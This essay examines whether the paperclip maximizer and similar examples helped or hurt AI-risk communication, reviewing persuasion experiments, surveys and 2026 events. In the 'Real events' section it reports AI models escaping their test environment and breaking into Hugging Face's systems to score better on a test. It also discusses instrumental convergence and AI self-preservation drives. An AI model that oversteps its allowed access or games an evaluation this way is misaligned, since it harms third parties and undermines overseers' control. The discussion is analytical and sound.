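The arithmetic partly favors the people giving the warning, because a catastrophe can happen in more than one way. Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 23%, and a critic who shows that one of them is impossible lowers this only to about 19%. Real routes aren't independent, since most of them need a powerful AI with a bad goal, and a good argument against that shared step would make all of those less likely at once. The argument over premises therefore matters more than the argument over any particular scenario. But people can also use the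 existence of other routes as an excuse. Someone who answers every refuted scenario by saying that there are others is no longer making a testable claim.

A warning without a story has the opposite weakness. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a 22-word sentence that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the sentence didn't explain how AI could cause extinction, critics had no weak step to attack, but readers had to decide whether to trust the people who signed.

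### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

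Both got attention for their warnings because of who they were, without needing a paperclip or any other story. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Some people saw the statement as a blunder, and others as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares.

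The public then asked how it would happen. Coxon said he needed to work on explaining this and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Journalists tried to describe some. Brown (2026) published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* on September 17. On September 23 the Associated Press published another explainer, which ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Its first sentence lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth transformed into paper clip factories.

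The three items in that sentence are of different kinds, and the AP's reporters wrote much more about disease and war than about the factories. A RAND report they cited found that safeguards on nuclear weapons at present prevent AI from causing their use, though this might change if armed forces gave AI a part in the decision. The same report described a scenario in which people direct an attack with engineered diseases. The scenarios that experts can describe in most detail are thus mostly about people misusing AI, while the scenario the paperclip stands for, an AI that acts on its own, is still the hardest to describe convincingly.

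Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, dismissed the extinction arguments. He told the AP that they were "sci-fi", that they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking" and that they helped the leading laboratories recruit. He could be right about recruitment, but that has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. His remark also shows that ten years of newer examples about cleaning robots and coffee, and of forecasts with dates, had done little to persuade some listeners, since an expert who works on real attacks still used "sci-fi", the word people had used about the paperclips.

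Amodei, who co-wrote the paper on the cleaning robot and now ran Anthropic, had moved in the other direction. Days after Coxon's resignation, he published an essay that, according to Franzen, said AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Other people accepted the worry but doubted that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, complained that warnings jump from an AI vastly more intelligent than people to one that exterminates them, as though the steps between were obvious. A superintelligence could negotiate, make itself indispensable, or leave for a solar system full of unused matter and energy. Franzen thought an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it.

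The paperclip maximizer addresses Franzen's objection through the orthogonality thesis, but it works less well against Kornetzke's. A machine trying to make as many clips as possible would use both the asteroids and the Earth, but one that needed only a limited number might well leave Earth. None of the newer examples deals with either objection as quickly, which may be why the AP was still using the paperclip maximizer.

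### Real events

A real event avoids Kaufman's complaint, since nobody can say it would never happen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. The harm was limited.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered the Hugging Face hack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared, and that many called it a "warning shot". Experts in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) used it to warn about more powerful systems, and researchers have since used it in tests of which messages persuade people. It has much in common with the paperclip story, since the goal was trivial and nothing suggests that the models had anything against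 Hugging Face.

The incident also had an ordinary explanation, and debate soon turned to it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI hadn't restricted the models properly and that they had followed a logical path to their goal. He criticized commentators who saw an "emergent AI society" in the models' messages to one another, and thought these commentators were repeating the companies' advertising. The outside investigators at METR, which evaluates AI models, did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so nobody outside the company can fully settle how much of the fault was human.

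Higgins's point about exaggeration is fair, and it resembles what happened to grey goo, when correcting the most dramatic version made the whole worry look mistaken. But his own account is not very reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will logically pursue its task through any door people leave open. People also say of the paperclip factory that somebody should have locked the door. The models were trying to get a better score, however, and there is no sign that they would have gone on to seize more computers once they had it. The incident doesn't show that a stronger system would do so, and anyone who believes it would still needs an argument.

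## Did the cartoonish examples help or hurt? What do experiments and surveys show?

Since 2016, several researchers have tested how people respond to warnings about AI. But nobody seems to have tested the paperclip maximizer on its own, so the evidence about its effect is indirect.

### The case on each side

One argument that the examples helped is that they spread easily. Chen opened a magazine article with paper clips in 2014, and the Associated Press was still using the example twelve years later. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about". The paperclip story also shows in a sentence or two how an AI could cause harm without malice.

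The stories may also have recruited people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who wrote for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved everyone in the AI safety community to act, but they don't say which warnings. People who found the same warnings ridiculous never joined the community, so its members can't tell us how often that happened.

The first argument that the examples hurt is that they are easy to mock. In 2023 a Washington Post article, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". The same expert who praised the stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books warned that an easy subject isn't necessarily where the greatest risk lies. A striking example can also go out of date. An AI Frontiers article headlined "Today's AIs Aren't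 Paperclip Maximizers" needed a second sentence in its headline to say that they might still be risky.

Some writers think the strange examples were never necessary. Scott Alexander wrote in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2020) that Russell's *Human Compatible* starts with machines that shop for food and book appointments, yet reaches some of the same extreme questions as Bostrom.

The cartoonish examples could have both helped and hurt. A story might bring a few hundred committed people into a field while leading a much larger audience to dismiss it. Whether that is good for the field overall depends on whether it needs researchers or public support more.

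### The nearest thing to a test of the paperclip

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), about three thousand of Alexander's readers each read one of five essays and answered some questions. He had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether someone else had already written a better one. The last digit of each reader's birth date decided which essay they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

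In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reported that four essays raised readers' concern about AI risk by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. About two thirds of the increase remained a month later, and the four essays were about equally effective.

One of the four, by Lyle Cantor, told the paperclip story. It was about a fifth as long as the others and, by Cantor's account, did only slightly worse. Over the following month, its readers lost more of their new concern than the other groups did, which Alexander attributed to chance. The experiment can't separate the effect of the paperclips from that of Cantor's style, which several commenters found dry.

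One reader did give up at the paperclips, because the passage felt patronizing rather than silly. Cantor had written that readers would surely expect a clever machine to realize that paperclips are a stupid use of the world's resources. This reader had grown up on science fiction and expected no such thing. Cantor explained that the passage was for the vast majority, who would make that mistake, but such a passage can annoy readers who don't.

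Alexander also asked how likely people thought each step of the argument was. Their average answers before and after reading suggest which step most needed support.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within a year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

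Readers most doubted the steps about timing and speed, which the paperclip story assumes. They were already fairly willing to believe that a superintelligence might turn against people, the step the story supports best.

These were readers of a blog that had discussed AI risk for years. About 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. A commenter suggested that people may agree with an essay out of politeness when a writer they like is asking. The one-month figure is less certain than the first one because 1,280 people who took the first questionnaire didn't take the second.

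Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller test on people with no special interest in the subject. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked how it had changed their concern and their support for regulation. Twenty were Wilson's friends and relatives, and the rest were paid participants from the survey site Prolific.

One text made the same argument as the paperclip maximizer without mentioning paperclips. It compared AI to King Midas's wish, described a program that learned to pause Tetris forever just before losing, and imagined an AI that tries to get more computing power and avoid being switched off while designing a nuclear power plant. This text raised concern least, with an average score of 1.24. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88. But if all four texts were equally effective, differences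 this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time, so the ranking is only weak evidence.

Wilson concluded more confidently that a few minutes of reading can change people's minds, since 79% said they were more concerned. That is also doubtful, because no comparison group read an unrelated text, and participants asked whether the warning they had just read made them more worried could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for.

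### Ten arguments and a control

In September 2024 Katja Grace published AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes a poll she ran with Nathan Young. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Respondents first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

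Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a control. Grace and Young introduced the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

After reading a real argument, people raised their estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Only two arguments, both real, did worse at raising estimates than the argument about music. Yet people rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, so their ratings of how compelling the other arguments were don't tell us much.

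The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which include the paperclip maximizer, came next. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts who gave a 5% chance of extinction, while the people in the poll had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One commenter suggested that many of them may have lowered their estimates to be closer to the experts'.

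In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The effect of the counterarguments matters more for real debates than the small average gain does, because people seldom hear a warning about AI without also hearing someone mock it. A warning that works in a survey without counterarguments may have no effect, or backfire, once a critic has replied.

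Grace called the poll "scrappy" and said she and Young hadn't checked it carefully for errors. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range, and those who pressed buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. A shift of 1.3 points is small compared with those differences. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

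### Do stories of doom distract people from present harms?

Some critics say that cartoonish examples do harm even when people believe them, because they distract from problems such as biased software and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. All three took place in the United States, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain.

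Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human survival, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently make people care less about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they thought such harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance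 after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

This is the best-designed of the public experiments, and it is strong evidence against the idea that hearing about doom makes people indifferent to bias or job losses. It doesn't settle the larger complaint, which is partly about how governments, journalists and donors use limited time and money. A parliamentary committee, for example, can hold only so many hearings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the qualified claim that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

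Doom stories may make people more critical of present-day AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, the main fear in such texts.

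The same study also tested the complaint that writers mislead people by describing AI as if it had thoughts and desires, as the paperclip story does when it says the machine "wants" paperclips. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, either with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to their views. A text's claims seem to matter more than whether it makes the machine sound human, at least after one sitting.

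### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which warnings would make people act. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method prevents people from rating every message as very important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and worst or second worst in most groups of the public, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six. Vivid messages could also do badly. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

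The paper suggests that messages about existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations would apply to a message about a paperclip factory, but the experiment tested only which messages people preferred, not why.

The method shows only which messages do better than others. Ranking last among six themes doesn't mean a message has no effect, let alone that it puts people off. Someone might support regulation because of extinction risk and still find a message about children more moving.

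Some evidence also counts against the explanation about personal connection. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey of 403 people for the website Clearer Thinking. About 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Of 16 worries, the greatest were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. People evidently can care about dangers beyond their own lives, but they worry more about ones they have seen in the news.

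If ridicule were the main obstacle, people who reject warnings about extinction should often say that the idea sounds like science fiction. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with that year's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* classifies the reasons they gave, sometimes more than one per person.

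| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |

Very few people mentioned science fiction. One respondent wrote that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, "so it feels like we're not close to this". Another thought an AI would have no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. The paperclip maximizer answers that second objection very well, but only one in twenty of the people who disagreed had raised a similar objection. The story doesn't address the view of the much larger group who thought the danger was too far away.

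The statement contained no cartoonish example, so the survey doesn't show how people would have reacted to one. People may also be reluctant to write that they find something ridiculous, and a vague sense that the subject is silly could lie behind an answer like "other problems matter more". Still, the results suggest that better examples alone would win over only a minority of the people who disagreed.

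### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, the opinion-research firm Engagious compared a warning from famous people with a warning based on an event. Conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of these tests.

In late July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed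 plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

In August, participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Nobody had asked them to, but the new script had invited the comparison by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The comparison didn't seem to weaken the warning. This suggests that science fiction makes a danger sound silly when it is a listener's only reference, but can make the danger easier to picture once something similar has happened. Viewers of *The Day After*, for example, already knew about Hiroshima.

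This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part or who paid for the work, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Engagious was looking for a script that would build support for regulation, and wasn't trying to isolate the effect of a single example.

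A longer series of surveys makes it more plausible that events matter. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who listed AI, which the question doesn't mention.

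| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

Each survey had only about 300 people, so chance could easily move a figure by five points in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain the last rise. The Observatory attributes that rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AIs going out of control. This is a guess, but the timing supports it.

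By the end of 2022, Bostrom's paper was 19 years old, his book had been out for eight years, and more than a million people had played Lantz's game, yet only one American in fourteen thought of AI when asked about extinction. The paperclip maximizer hadn't brought the danger to most people's minds. It may still have mattered later, by giving journalists a ready-made story once events had made people curious about AI.

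### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes with objections collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

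Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it.

How much people already knew made a large difference. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments, or perhaps Kestin's objections meant more to them, but two people are too few to tell.

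Someone who spends an evening at an event with that title is unlikely to be a typical skeptic, and 93% of the 89 agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Soares was also one of the two people reporting on the effect of his own talk. But the result does show that an hour of argument can do more than a paragraph can, because people could ask "why wouldn't you just" do something else and get an answer.

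### What experts know and what puts them off

If the paperclip maximizer was meant to teach AI researchers about instrumental convergence, it mostly failed to make the term familiar to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which is too low.) Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, the idea behind Roko's AI, well or fairly well.

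In the survey, 51% of the experts agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, though fewer knew the name for this idea. They may have got it from the paperclip story, films, Russell's coffee robot or their own thinking, but the survey had no question about the source.

Field also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. The ten answers he printed varied, and none mentioned paperclips. One person said it was the idea that AIs "will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Others named the belief that people can simply turn off a badly behaved AI, and the assumption that all the warnings are about language models. One thought the real danger was evil corporations, not evil AI.

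Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, perhaps partly because public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concern, such as *The Terminator*. This is possible, but the correlation is weak (−0.23), and familiarity would account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, who knew the term and were by far the most worried, so they could have produced much of the correlation on their own. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation.

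Field then gave each expert one of four readings. One was a piece by Russell, and another was the Bill Joy essay that helped make grey goo famous. None of the readings changed the experts' views much. Only 111 of the 1,090 people he contacted answered the survey, and 87 of them reached the last part.

Some experts dislike the whole style of argument that the paperclip maximizer belongs to. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers, and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They liked a talk by Joe Carlsmith least. His six-premise argument is among the most careful of its kind, so replacing the paperclips with something more sober may not be enough to persuade these readers. However, a commenter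 noted that the top-rated reading hardly discussed the risk, so the researchers may have liked it because it didn't try to convince them of anything uncomfortable.

Critics called the paperclip example silly because it was so specific, but leaving out an example also draws objections. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in one of Grace's expert surveys because its question about human extinction was posed "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He called the question vague and hyped-up. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace answered that it is still important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

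The deeper disagreements among experts may have little to do with examples. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and traced the disagreements mainly to forecasts and causal claims, and less to values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The paperclip story assumes an answer to both questions, so someone who shares LeCun's view could accept everything it was meant to show. However, podcast guests are mostly well-known people with settled opinions, and models did most of the sorting, though human coders checked the arguments of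 30 speakers.

### Small effects and interested researchers

The changes in opinion about catastrophe that researchers measured were usually small, and even an hour of argument at Harvard moved the average estimate by only about six points. None of these studies found that a single text transformed people's views, so one bad example probably didn't do enormous damage to an ordinary listener's views. But a reputation can build up over years of jokes, which a one-hour experiment would not detect.

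Many of the people who ran these studies want the public to worry more about AI, but their results don't always suit them. Trippenbach and colleagues believe AI poses a risk of extinction and still reported that messages about it did worst, which makes the finding more credible than if they had dismissed the risk. However, the finding also supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children first.

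Most of the studies also measure only what people say. In the AI Impacts poll, the median person gave an 11% chance of disaster before reading anything. One commenter observed that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected that. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranks low when people list the country's problems. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

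People can support AI rules without fearing extinction. In the first round of the Engagious tests, participants backed six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, the paperclip maximizer's effect on public fear could matter much less for policy than its defenders and critics suppose.

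### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would give people the same argument in different forms. One group would read the paperclip story as journalists usually tell it, another the same story about an AI that maximizes a company's revenue, and a third the reasoning with no example. A fourth would read about the Hugging Face incident, and a fifth something unrelated. All the texts would be the same length, and the four warnings would end with the same sentence about what might happen.

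Half of each group would then read a short, funny attack on what they had just read. The AI Impacts poll suggests that this could reverse the result. It would also test the main criticism of the paperclip story, that it is easy to mock. If the story did as well as the others without the attack but much worse with it, that would support the criticism.

The researchers would ask people how worried they were and what they thought the story was for, to find out how many took it as a prediction. They would also offer each person a small bonus and the chance to give some of it to a group working on AI safety, since giving away money is better evidence of concern than ticking a box. A month later, they would ask people to retell what they had read to somebody new, and check how much of the argument remained. That would test the strongest argument for the paperclip example, that it is easy to remember,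 along with Yudkowsky's complaint that retelling ruins it.

Such a study would have to be large. If people's concern on a 10-point scale typically varies by about 2.5 points around the average, researchers would need about 390 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two texts. The difference between two good texts is probably smaller, and detecting one of 0.2 points would take about 2,450 people per text, or more than 12,000 for all five. With 25 people per text, as in Wilson's pilot, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about two points, four times the whole effect of Alexander's essays.

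Such experiments can't show whether the paperclip maximizer brought people into the field. That would require asking AI safety researchers what first interested them, and asking the same question of machine-learning researchers who heard about the problem around the same time and decided to ignore it. The second group is harder to find, and almost everything known about recruitment comes from the first.
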